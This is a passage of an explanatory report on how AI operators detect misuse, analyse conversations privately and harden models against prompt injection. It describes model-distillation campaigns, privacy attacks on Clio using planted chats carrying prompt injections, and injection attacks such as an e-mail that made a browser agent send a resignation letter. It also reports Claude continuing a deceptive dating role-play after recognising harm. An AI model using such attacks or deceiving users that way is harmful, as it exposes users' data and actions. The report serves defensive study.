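Fortune (2026) asked where copying ends and standard industry practice begins. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the February accusations. Anthropic competes with all three and cites the campaigns to support American export controls on advanced chips, so it has an interest in how people interpret the numbers.

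Other operators have described similar activity. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models. TechInformed cites a Google report of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini model. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that Google did not name those responsible. The similarity of these accounts makes it more likely that large-scale copying took place, although all three companies compete with the firms under suspicion.

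There is far less evidence about how much the copying helped. Anthropic claimed in February that the Chinese developers' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on what they had extracted. A count of exchanges cannot establish this. Testing the claim would require training the same model with and without the copied material, and outsiders do not have the data to do so.

Operators already knew that a service's answers can reveal parts of its model. They learned from their logs how much copying was happening and who was doing it.

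#### Countermeasures, and the replies to them

After the February cases, Anthropic built classifiers to detect this kind of traffic and tightened its checks on education, research and start-up accounts, which the copiers had exploited most. It also replaced the full text of Claude's reasoning, which is more useful for training, with a summary. After Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to recover the full text, Anthropic restricted how new accounts could alter earlier parts of a conversation with Claude Fable 5.1. It can also require users it finds suspicious to prove their identity.

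OpenAI reports a sharp improvement from similar measures. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* describes an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover hidden reasoning from an earlier request. They succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. The attackers adapted to the system's responses, which makes the test stronger than one that uses a fixed list of prompts, but OpenAI designed and scored the test itself.

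Another OpenAI experiment suggests that hiding the reasoning may protect less than that fall implies. The company trained one copy of a smaller model on a larger model's exact reasoning and another on the summaries that ordinary users see. The copy trained on the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, it was ahead only when both copies could use the most computation OpenAI tested.

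### How operators find the accounts

In the February cases, 24,000 accounts produced 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 each. A busy programmer could reach that number without trying to copy anything. One of the prompts, as Anthropic paraphrases it, is a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Such a request becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

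Anthropic linked the accounts using both the content of their requests and information about those requests. Some of DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Anthropic also used network addresses to link accounts to the same organisation, and matched other details of the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services.

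Developers can use tips from outside to find misuse by people whose conversations contain almost nothing forbidden. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false identities, to earn money for their government. Building web interfaces made up 61% of their activity and general programming another 26%, much like ordinary web development. Anthropic found the accounts by starting from public reports and adding information that other organisations shared privately.

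A fraudulent dating business shows how hard it can be for a model to detect misuse from a single conversation. The business sent about 2.36 million messages through Claude in two weeks, using it to play invented people on a network of dating apps. Customers who believed they were talking to real people paid to continue. The standing instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, where users know they are chatting with a character, and neither the charges nor the deception was visible in any single exchange. Missing context does not explain every failure, however, because in a few sampled cases Claude's reasoning identified the harm, sometimes after a user had mentioned a serious illness, and Claude still answered in character.

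Payment and identity data can also point to the wrong person. Businesses connect their software to a model with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding ransoms, took such a key from a victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In Anthropic's records, that activity would have appeared under the name of the key's owner.

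Finding the accounts behind misuse does not end it. After Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it had traced to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to a second pool of accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also describes a preference for examining patterns of behaviour over isolated exchanges. Searching for such patterns means retaining and analysing innocent users' activity too, and some of those users will be flagged by mistake, which the next section covers.

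### Users missing from the record

Anthropic says that it chose the most notable and novel cases for its September 2026 report, and that they are not typical of misuse. Such reports are therefore a poor basis for judging how misuse has changed. The medical spam and racist role-play of 2022 would probably not be notable enough for a threat report in 2026, even if they were as common as ever. Ordinary fraud certainly continues. NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) describes a scam aimed at Indonesian men that, by OpenAI's estimate, probably cheated hundreds of victims a month.

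The reports also seldom give the figures needed to calculate a rate. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts the Russian and Iranian groups had used. Even a complete list of banned accounts would leave out people the operator failed to notice and everyone who used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer without an operator logging the conversations.

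Better safeguards can make misuse disappear from an operator's records without stopping it. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable model and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. Anthropic could see part of this move because Claude Opus 4.6 is its own model, but it would have seen nothing more if Zhipu had turned to an open-weight model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages, so each company may see only a fragment of an operation. Anthropic's suggestion that its cases probably reflect all frontier models is plausible, but Anthropic cannot confirm this from its own logs.

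Operators could help outsiders estimate how many abusive accounts they miss by publishing how many each detection method finds and how many both find. Anthropic found its 832 accounts through automated safeguards and human investigations. In an invented example, automated checks find 500 abusive accounts, investigators find 400, and 100 are on both lists. The automated checks therefore caught a quarter of the accounts that investigators found. If they catch a quarter of all abusive accounts, there are about 2,000 in total, of which the company has found 800 and missed 1,200. The true number would probably be higher, because investigators often start from automated alerts, which inflates the overlap, and a careful attacker may escape both methods. The estimate would still give outsiders a rough minimum for the number of abusive accounts, which they cannot get from a selection of striking cases.

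## Measuring ordinary use without reading every conversation

An operator cannot count abusive accounts, or notice a failure that nobody predicted, without examining conversations. Most conversations belong to people who have done nothing wrong, and many contain medical questions, contracts or passwords. Every employee, contractor or program with access to the conversations adds a way for them to leak. Deleting them early protects users but destroys evidence of misuse. Since 2024, operators have tried to ease this conflict by having models read the conversations and showing people only summaries or counts.

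### What people tell a chatbot

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examined what real users disclosed to OpenAI's models and found identifying details in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. Such details can appear even in tasks that don't sound personal, since someone who wants a letter translated usually pastes in the whole letter, including the names. The researchers also found that searching for names and numbers misses much sensitive content, such as accounts of drug use or sexual preferences. A colleague may also recognize who wrote a message that mentions a rare illness and a small employer, even if it names nobody.

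Much of this research relies on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to chat models and agreed to have their chats collected. These users may have been more careful than people who think nobody is reading their chats.

Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, searched WildChat for questions about digital security and privacy. They found 14,727 among 1.7 million English prompts, or under 1%, and closely read 450 of them. A third of those asked for general knowledge, such as what a technical term means. About 21% wanted help with practical problems such as a blocked account, and 12% wanted protection, for example from a fraudster. Another 10% were about the model itself, including requests for its API key and questions about whether it knew that users' conversations were being recorded. About 7% sought help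 with attacks, evading controls or spying on someone.

These percentages do not describe WildChat as a whole, because the researchers took 50 prompts from each of nine subjects, regardless of how common each subject was. They also excluded conversations already labelled toxic, which probably removed some harmful requests.

A prompt does not always reveal what its author intends, as with the extortionist who posed as a security tester. One user told the model to act as a security consultant and list 100 ways to exploit a browser so that "we can review and fix them".

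Some failures are also invisible in any single conversation. Kim and colleagues put 270 of the questions to five models, ten times each. GPT 5.5 averaged a good score on 98% of them, and the open-weight model Llama 4 on 47%. But two highly rated answers from Claude 4.7 contradicted each other about what a secure web connection guarantees, and a reviewer who saw only one of them would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

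### How Clio works

In December 2024 Anthropic described a system that looks for patterns across conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains how the system turns a sample of chats into a map of topics without showing analysts the chats.

Suppose Dora writes to Claude: "My landlord at 14 Elm Street won't fix the mould in my son's room. Help me write to him." A small model, instructed to leave out private details, reads the conversation and answers a fixed set of questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Each answer is called a facet. The facet for what Dora wanted might be "asks for help with a letter to a landlord about mould".

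Another model converts that sentence into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into k clusters. It starts with k centre points, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. Dora's request ends up near other complaints about housing.

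Clio then discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. For each remaining cluster, a larger model reads a sample of the facets and writes a title and a short description, again without private details. A final model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private. Analysts see the remaining clusters, arranged from broad topics to narrow ones. The researchers estimated the cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, so 10 million would cost about $4,900.

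To check Clio's clusters, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct topic from a list of 20 broad ones, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy was only 84% on artificial chats about harmful subjects, which matter most to an investigator, though the researchers partly blame the quality of those chats.

As a privacy check, a model rated the material at each stage for a sample of 5,000 real conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained details that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation. The share fell to about 1.5% after the first summaries, and none of the cluster descriptions contained such details.

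That zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sample contained far fewer descriptions than conversations. If each cluster held 100 conversations, as the researchers assume in their cost estimate, there would be about 50 descriptions. By the rule of three, finding zero in 50 is consistent with a true rate of up to 6%. The judge and the final filter were also both models, so they could overlook the same kind of detail. The judge was correct on about 98% of 1,237 test examples, but the private details in those examples were fictional and inserted by the researchers.

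### What Clio found

Clio's main advantage over a targeted search is that nobody has to decide beforehand what to look for. It revealed a network of accounts that all requested search-engine keywords on the same topic, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. A search for matching text would have missed some of the abuse that Clio grouped together.

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to find mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. The classifiers wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures and requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in one cluster of role-play with sensitive themes and no constraints.

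Anthropic relaxes Clio's privacy protections when it uses Clio to investigate misuse. It keeps small clusters, skips the final privacy check and can link the results to accounts. A few authorised employees can then read flagged conversations. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* tells users that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations and never analyses a specific individual's behaviour, which fairly describes its use in research but not in safety investigations.

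Even without those protections, Clio is poor at finding a single extreme case of misuse, because it looks for patterns that many conversations share.

### Getting private details out of the summaries

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an outsider could defeat Clio's protections. They attacked a copy they ran themselves, using artificial medical chats mixed with conversations from WildChat. They planted chats that resembled a chosen patient's so that Clio would put them in the same cluster. A minimum cluster size of 50 offers little protection if 49 of the chats come from the attacker. The planted chats also contained prompt injections aimed at the models that write the summaries.

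The researchers knew only a patient's age, gender and one symptom, but they recovered the patient's medical history in up to 65% of cases. When the attack produced an answer, it was almost always right. Automated privacy checks missed major leaks. The attack worked on fewer patients when the data contained many more conversations.

Anthropic acknowledged the risk when the researchers reported it, but commented on how feasible the attack would be in practice. *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), which Anthropic published in August, describes an outside audit of Clio, by then called Anthropic Insights. A team at Imperial College London had two weeks to identify users from a set of cluster descriptions, but could not. The team did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster sizes substantially.

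The audit did not settle the dispute, because Anthropic had largely ruled out planted chats. Anthropic argued that attackers would not know a study's dates or questions in advance, and that their chats would have to be selected by random sampling. Annamalai and colleagues reply that a researcher in the programme, or an acquaintance, could know the study's design, and that malicious actors may already be able to insert millions of conversations.

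Random sampling protects users better than this reply suggests. In the experiments, the patient's chat was always in the data. In a real study, it would also have to be sampled, and an attacker can't make that more likely by planting more chats. Suppose a study samples 250,000 conversations from a hypothetical total of 100 million. Any given chat has a 1 in 400 chance of inclusion, so even an attack that works 65% of the time when the chat is included would expose it only about once in 600 attempts. The odds would be better if the target discussed the illness every day, or if the attacker were willing to target any patient who fitted the description.

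A formal guarantee would not depend on such guesses about the attacker. The best-known kind is differential privacy, which in its basic form requires that any result be at most e^ε times as likely with one person's data as without it, and vice versa. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.105, so the result reveals very little about whether that person's data was used. Tamkin and colleagues considered such guarantees difficult to apply to Clio's free-text descriptions, although Annamalai and colleagues point to a system called Urania that provides them. The protection usually reduces detail, because it has to blur or drop any pattern that only a few people produce, and that pattern could be the start of an attack.

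### Counting topics, and letting outsiders ask the questions

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's main study of ordinary use, sorted messages into categories chosen beforehand. It found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, while programming made up a relatively small share. According to Harvard Business School, the study covered about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Software removed identifying details, models sorted the messages, and no one on the research team saw what users had written.

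Fixed categories make it easy to compare months, but they are a poor way to discover anything unforeseen, because a new kind of message is put in the nearest existing category. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* points out that the study also left out business and education accounts, under-18s and people who were not logged in.

More recently, Anthropic has let outside researchers choose the questions. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes studies by teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, and the teams received only clusters and counts. The Stanford team found that over half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard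 to undo. Conversations in which people wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial matters, were the most likely to involve such tasks.

The privacy protections made mistakes hard to detect, because nobody could compare a surprising result with the conversations behind it. The teams first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic removed all results from one Oxford question because it suspected the wording had led the model to answer incorrectly.

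Anthropic also warns against asking the model to name a problem in every conversation, because it will find one even where Claude behaved properly. The cluster descriptions tend to overstate safety problems, partly because the instructions favour clear descriptions of harm. Investigators can therefore use a large cluster of "concerning" chats to decide where to look, but not to estimate how common the harm is.

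### Why most alarms are false

When misuse is rare, even an accurate classifier can flag mostly innocent conversations. Classifiers that look for a rare topic in encrypted chats have the same problem. Suppose 10 million conversations include 100 cases of misuse, and a classifier catches 99% of those cases but wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations. It will flag 99 real cases and about 10,000 innocent conversations, so only about 1% of the conversations it flags will involve misuse.

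More generally, let π be the share of conversations that are misuse, s the share of misuse that the classifier catches and f the share of innocent conversations it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are correct is πs / (πs + (1 − π)f). When π is tiny, reducing f helps far more than raising s:

| Innocent conversations wrongly flagged | False alarms | Real cases caught | Share of flags that are misuse |
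|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 99 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 99 | 50% |

A reviewer who spent five minutes on each conversation flagged at the 0.1% rate would need about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks. They would spend nearly all of that time reading the chats of people who had done nothing wrong.

A second classifier with the same error rates would leave 98 real cases and only about 10 false alarms if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Such mistakes are seldom independent, because the same text, such as a CV full of names and addresses, could confuse both classifiers. Looking for coordinated accounts, as Anthropic did to detect distillation, is often more productive.

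A classifier's published accuracy can be misleading for the same reason. In a test by Kim and colleagues, 98% of the prompts that their classifier labelled as security or privacy questions were labelled correctly. But they had used keywords to find enough of these questions for the test, so the questions made up 15% of the test prompts (74 of 500), compared with under 1% of the full collection. The published figures imply about one false alarm among the other 426 prompts. At that rate, 1.7 million prompts would produce about 4,000 false alarms, more than a quarter of the 14,727 questions the researchers reported. The true number is probably lower, because the keyword search had picked out unusually confusing prompts. A rate estimated from a single error is also unreliable. Still, the 98% may not hold for the full collection.

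### People who read the chats

Some human reading is hard to avoid, since someone has to check whether the models are right. Even to validate Clio, Anthropic's staff read 200 conversations and compared them with Clio's summaries. OpenAI has people read far more chats.

In September, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, to improve the model's replies. He had seen internal documents and some of the prompts. According to International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a reviewer summarises what the user wanted and then rates several possible replies from one to seven. One aim is to make ChatGPT less flattering. This work is separate from safety checks, so contractors may read conversations that do not look suspicious.

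The reviewers do not see usernames, and OpenAI first runs the chats through its Privacy Filter. OpenAI told Cox that the filter is more likely to miss details in short conversations. Reviewers also receive a summary of the user's memories, which can include personal context and sometimes a location. Details that are harmless on their own can identify someone when combined. For example, in a town of 50,000 where one person in 500 has a certain job and one in 100 has a certain illness, only one person on average has both, if the two are unrelated.

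Many users probably did not know about the reviewers. In some chats, users had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation secret. Consumer chats are eligible for review unless the user has turned off ChatGPT's training setting. When Cox's outlet, 404 Media, asked whether OpenAI had ever explicitly told users that contractors might read their prompts, the company did not answer directly. After publication, it pointed to a public page, which users would have had to find themselves, saying that humans may review content to "improve model performance".

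Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. The Insider reports that Anthropic does so only for users who have turned on the relevant privacy setting, and that the company first removes account identifiers such as e-mail addresses.

### Deletion, and the court order that suspended it

The longer an operator keeps a conversation, the longer it is at risk of exposure through theft, a contractor's carelessness or a software fault. But deleting conversations quickly can leave investigators without evidence. OpenAI took 81 days to fix ZombieAgent, the attack on ChatGPT's memory and connectors. If a victim had deleted the affected chats in the first week and OpenAI had erased them 30 days later, they would have been gone well before the fix. Operators also want old conversations for training. In August 2025 Anthropic extended retention from 30 days to five years for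 consumers who let it train on their chats, and said the longer period would also help it improve its misuse classifiers.

Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* reports that turning off the training setting does not affect chats already collected, and that an anonymised copy of a chat may remain in a dataset after the user deletes the original. OpenAI may be unable to find that copy, just as it could not trace the owners of the images its agents had published.

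A court can also order a company to stop using a deletion system that works. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles, and later argued that deleted chats might contain evidence of ChatGPT reproducing those articles. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order explicitly included chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and chats that privacy laws might require it to delete.

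OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. It objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users, but a district judge upheld the order in June. The order affected the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most API customers. OpenAI said that it stored the data separately and that only a small legal and security team could access it.

OpenAI's general duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, but it still had to keep what it had already saved for the case. In November Wang ordered it to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Most of the people who wrote those chats had no connection with the lawsuit.

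To keep a promise to delete, an operator therefore has to find and erase every copy, including those in backups and research datasets, and the law has to allow it. The operator cannot guarantee that the law will, because a court may decide that someone else's need for evidence outweighs a user's request. The order did not affect business customers with zero-data-retention agreements, under which OpenAI does not store their requests or the replies. Those customers had the best protection, but if one of them misused the model, OpenAI would have no stored conversations to search.

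## From a finding to a repair, and how repairs are measured

An operator that has the conversations, or a good report from outside, still has to repair the flaw. Much of this is ordinary software maintenance, but a model may follow the instructions in a malicious text on one run and ignore them on the next, which makes it harder to reproduce a failure and to show that a repair has worked.

### The steps of a repair

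Engineers first reproduce the failure. If a hidden instruction takes over an agent in 5% of runs, they need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Checking the repair also takes many runs, because an unrepaired agent would still pass 30 in a row about one time in five.

Developers also contain the damage, often before they know the cause, by switching off a feature or blocking an address. In 2025, for example, OpenAI removed the sharing option that had put conversations into search results. The next section covers larger measures, including OpenAI's response to the problems with its long-running agent. When developers look for the cause, they may find several. EchoLeak worked because a classifier missed the e-mail, a filter missed the link and an approved Teams service passed on the data. Microsoft could have stopped the published attack by fixing any one of these flaws, but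 attackers could still have used the other two.

The engineers then choose where to make the repair. Training the model to ignore hidden instructions protects every product that uses the model, but only makes failure less likely. A classifier is quicker to update, but it misses some attacks and blocks some harmless text. Permissions, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent sends mail, work even when nobody recognises the attack, if the user reads the request before approving it. Removing the feature is the most certain repair, but users can no longer use it.

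Finally, the engineers add the attack to the tests that every later version must pass, and ask attackers who know about the repair to get around it. A repair can pass the first check but fail the second. OpenAI's first repair of Deep Research stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, which would presumably have blocked the attack in Radware's original e-mail, but Radware got around the repair within two months by supplying ready-made addresses.

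### How Google trained Gemini to resist hidden instructions

Google has published an unusually full account of such a repair, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). In its test conversations, a user mentioned private information, such as a passport number, and then asked Gemini to summarise an e-mail or calendar entry written by an attacker. The attack succeeded only if Gemini called a tool that sent the correct information to the attacker. Since a real attacker would not know this information or the rest of the conversation, the same text had to work in many conversations.

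The researchers used programs to generate the attacks. One program, TAP, had a model propose texts and revise the most promising ones. Another, Actor-Critic, used a second model to criticise each attempt. A third, Beam Search, added random tokens to a plain request and kept those that made the leak more likely. Against a version of Gemini 2.0 without defences, at least one of these programs produced a text that worked in over 70% of conversations in every setting, and a highly successful text cost less than $10 to produce.

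The team first tried eight defences that left the model unchanged. One was a filter for improbable wording. When the team set it to flag 1% of harmless texts, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. A warning not to reveal private information, placed after the untrusted text, worked much better. It held TAP's success rate to 10.8% in the calendar test, even when TAP was refined against it. But the warning would also hinder users who wanted Gemini to send private information to someone they trusted.

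For Gemini 2.5, Google used adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks together with the correct responses. The researchers generated thousands of texts that had fooled the model, then added the warning to get correct replies. They discarded replies that still obeyed the attacker and trained the model to give the rest without the warning.

The success rate of attacks designed for Gemini 2.0 fell from 92% to 18% on 1,799 prompts. The researchers then reran the attack programs against Gemini 2.5 itself. The table gives the share of unseen conversations in which each program's best text worked.

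| Attack program | E-mail, Gemini 2.0 | E-mail, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Training almost completely stopped attacks that relied on random tokens, but did much less against fluent text. The training attacks did not include the calendar tool, which may explain why TAP remained so successful with it, although Actor-Critic's success fell more with the calendar than with e-mail. Shi and colleagues admit that without the new attacks they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

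Adding a one-sentence warning to the trained model's prompt cut TAP's success rate in the calendar test from 94.6% to 6.2%. In that test, the warning seems to have protected users more than the training did. The public version of Gemini has further safeguards that this experiment left out, so these percentages don't measure the risk to customers. The team also found that a model that follows instructions better can be easier to attack, so operators can't expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

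### Attackers who know the defence

The problem extends beyond Gemini. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose attack program. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

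Two of the defences make the user's request more prominent. One marks which parts of the prompt the model should trust, and the other repeats the request after the outside text. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while a search program that could adapt its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. One text it found presented the attacker's task as a step that the agent had to complete before starting the user's task. Repeating the user's request does not stop this attack, because the agent treats the attacker's task as part of that request.

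The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second. Human attackers succeeded in every scenario, including those where the fixed attacks had failed.

These attackers had advantages that many criminals lack. They had a great deal of computing power, in some tests they had access to the model's internal workings, and they attacked each defence on its own, whereas a product might combine several. Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether the defences work, not how much an attack costs, and that a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of processors is not secure in the way encryption is. This is a fair answer to a claim of near-perfect protection, but an operator that only wants to make attacks too expensive for ordinary thieves also needs to know the cost, which the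 success rate does not measure.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

Operators can run such attackers themselves before outsiders do. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacking model proposes a hidden instruction, and a simulator shows how the agent would reason and react. The attacker then revises the instruction several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI trains it with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards successful attacks so that the model produces more like them.

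In one attack it found, an e-mail in the user's inbox told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the e-mail and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI says the attacker can direct an agent through tens or even hundreds of steps, and found strategies that had not appeared in outside reports or the company's human red teaming.

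OpenAI trained a new version of the browser agent on these attacks, gave it to all Atlas users and strengthened the safeguards around it. Access to the agent's full reasoning gives OpenAI an advantage, since even the fragments of reasoning that ChatGPT displayed had helped Radware improve its e-mail. But OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much it helped. Zenity reported its attack on Atlas through a newsletter page in January 2026, about a month after the update. OpenAI thinks prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be "fully 'solved'".

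### A browser agent and its changing tests

Anthropic has published attack success rates for its browser agent since the first pilot of Claude for Chrome, now called Claude in Chrome. In August 2025, its safeguards reduced the rate from 23.6% to 11.2% when the agent acted without asking for approval. Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such an agent without complete protection. Anthropic did not recommend letting the agent act without approval. By default, users had to approve risky actions such as purchases and could choose which websites the agent could use.

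In November 2025 Anthropic tested the extension against a program that combined known attack techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Without added safeguards, Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 8.0% of the attacks it encountered. The original safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, and new ones to 1.4%. Anthropic acknowledged that even a rate of about 1% was a meaningful risk, but it extended access from a small group to all subscribers on its Max plan.

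The extension became available on every paid plan on 26 August 2026, according to @IT's *Claudeがブラウザを自律操作する「Claude in Chrome」一般提供* (2026). By then Anthropic had changed both the safeguards and the test. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that no attack in the old test succeeded against its newest models, even without safeguards, so it retired the test. For the new one, professional red-teamers wrote stronger attacks:

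| Model and safeguards | Old test, as rerun in 2026 | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 with the safeguards of November 2025 | 0% | 16.7% |
| Opus 5 without safeguards | 0% | 3.8% |
| Opus 5 with the safeguards of August 2026 | – | 0% |

The first row describes one model with one set of safeguards. Someone who chose the product in November 2025 because of the 1.4% figure would have had an agent that failed against one in six of these stronger attacks. The old safeguards still detected the attacks that Anthropic had been able to test in 2025, but they added little protection against the stronger ones, since Opus 4.5 without any safeguards failed at almost the same rate, 17.6%.

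The new result of zero calls for the same caution. The test has 129 scenarios with ten attempts in each, and @IT reports that the red-teamers wrote the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7. By the rule of three, no failures in 129 scenarios is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios. The result is weaker evidence about attackers who practise on the current model with its safeguards on. The test also covers only hidden instructions, so it could not have revealed the forged clicks that Manifold Security found in the same extension in July.

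Most of the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 came from the model itself, whose failure rate without safeguards fell from 17.6% to 3.8%. Two safeguards stopped the remaining attacks. Small classifiers called probes scan web pages and messages before Claude acts on them, and another classifier compares each action with the user's original request. The second safeguard has also replaced much of the approval that users used to give by hand. This repair reduces privacy. Anthropic tells users that the automatic check can see the latest browser screenshot, which may show a bank balance or someone else's e-mail, and that the company can keep a copy.

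When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to a library that it uses to train later models and safeguards. The attacks come from its own programs, outside red-teamers and monitoring of real use. Anthropic does not say how many come from each.

### Contests, bounties and one model's many scores

Public contests reveal attacks that operators' own staff might not think of. Gray Swan, a security firm, ran one with the UK AI Security Institute in which thousands of people attacked the models then available. Gray Swan then turned the attacks that worked on several models into a benchmark. By 2026 Anthropic's models scored so close to perfect that the benchmark could no longer measure differences between them.

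A second contest, whose partners included the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, led to a harder benchmark. It has 28 scenarios in which an attacker uses hidden text to try to make an agent steal data, destroy files or spend money, and 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against that model, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The score for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is not comparable, because contestants developed some of the attacks against that model during the contest.

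People in a live bounty can adapt their attacks, unlike a benchmark with a fixed set. Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a one-week bounty in 2026 with 11 new scenarios. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. The success rate ranged from 0.19% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 to 14.29% against the weakest model. It was 3.08% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 6.66% against Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Anthropic tested its own models without their extra product safeguards and the other models as customers receive them.

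Opus 4.8 appeared in enough of these tests to show how much the test determines the result:

| Test of Claude Opus 4.8, without safeguards unless stated | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|
| One-week bounty, all scenarios | 0.19% | – |
| One-week bounty, coding only | 0.41% | – |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker, coding | 7.03% | 23 of 40 |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker, controlling a computer | 7.14% | 7 of 14 |
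| Red-teamers' attacks, browser | 31.5% | 81 of 129 |
| Red-teamers' attacks, browser, with safeguards | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |

In coding, the automated attacker's success rate was about 17 times that of the people in the bounty. This doesn't show that people are worse attackers, because the program had practised on the same scenarios with earlier models, while the participants started with new scenarios and an unknown target. Each participant could also score only one success per scenario and model but fail any number of times, which lowered the human rate. The bounty made Opus 4.8 look safer than Anthropic's own tests did, whereas in the contest that Nasr and colleagues held, human attackers broke defences that had looked nearly perfect in their developers' tests.

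Models can even rank differently from one test to another. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. A buyer would therefore do better to look for the test closest to the intended use than for the lowest number.

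### Why a low rate may not be enough

As the first section explained, an attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. In general, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. When p is 1%, the chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 69th attempt.

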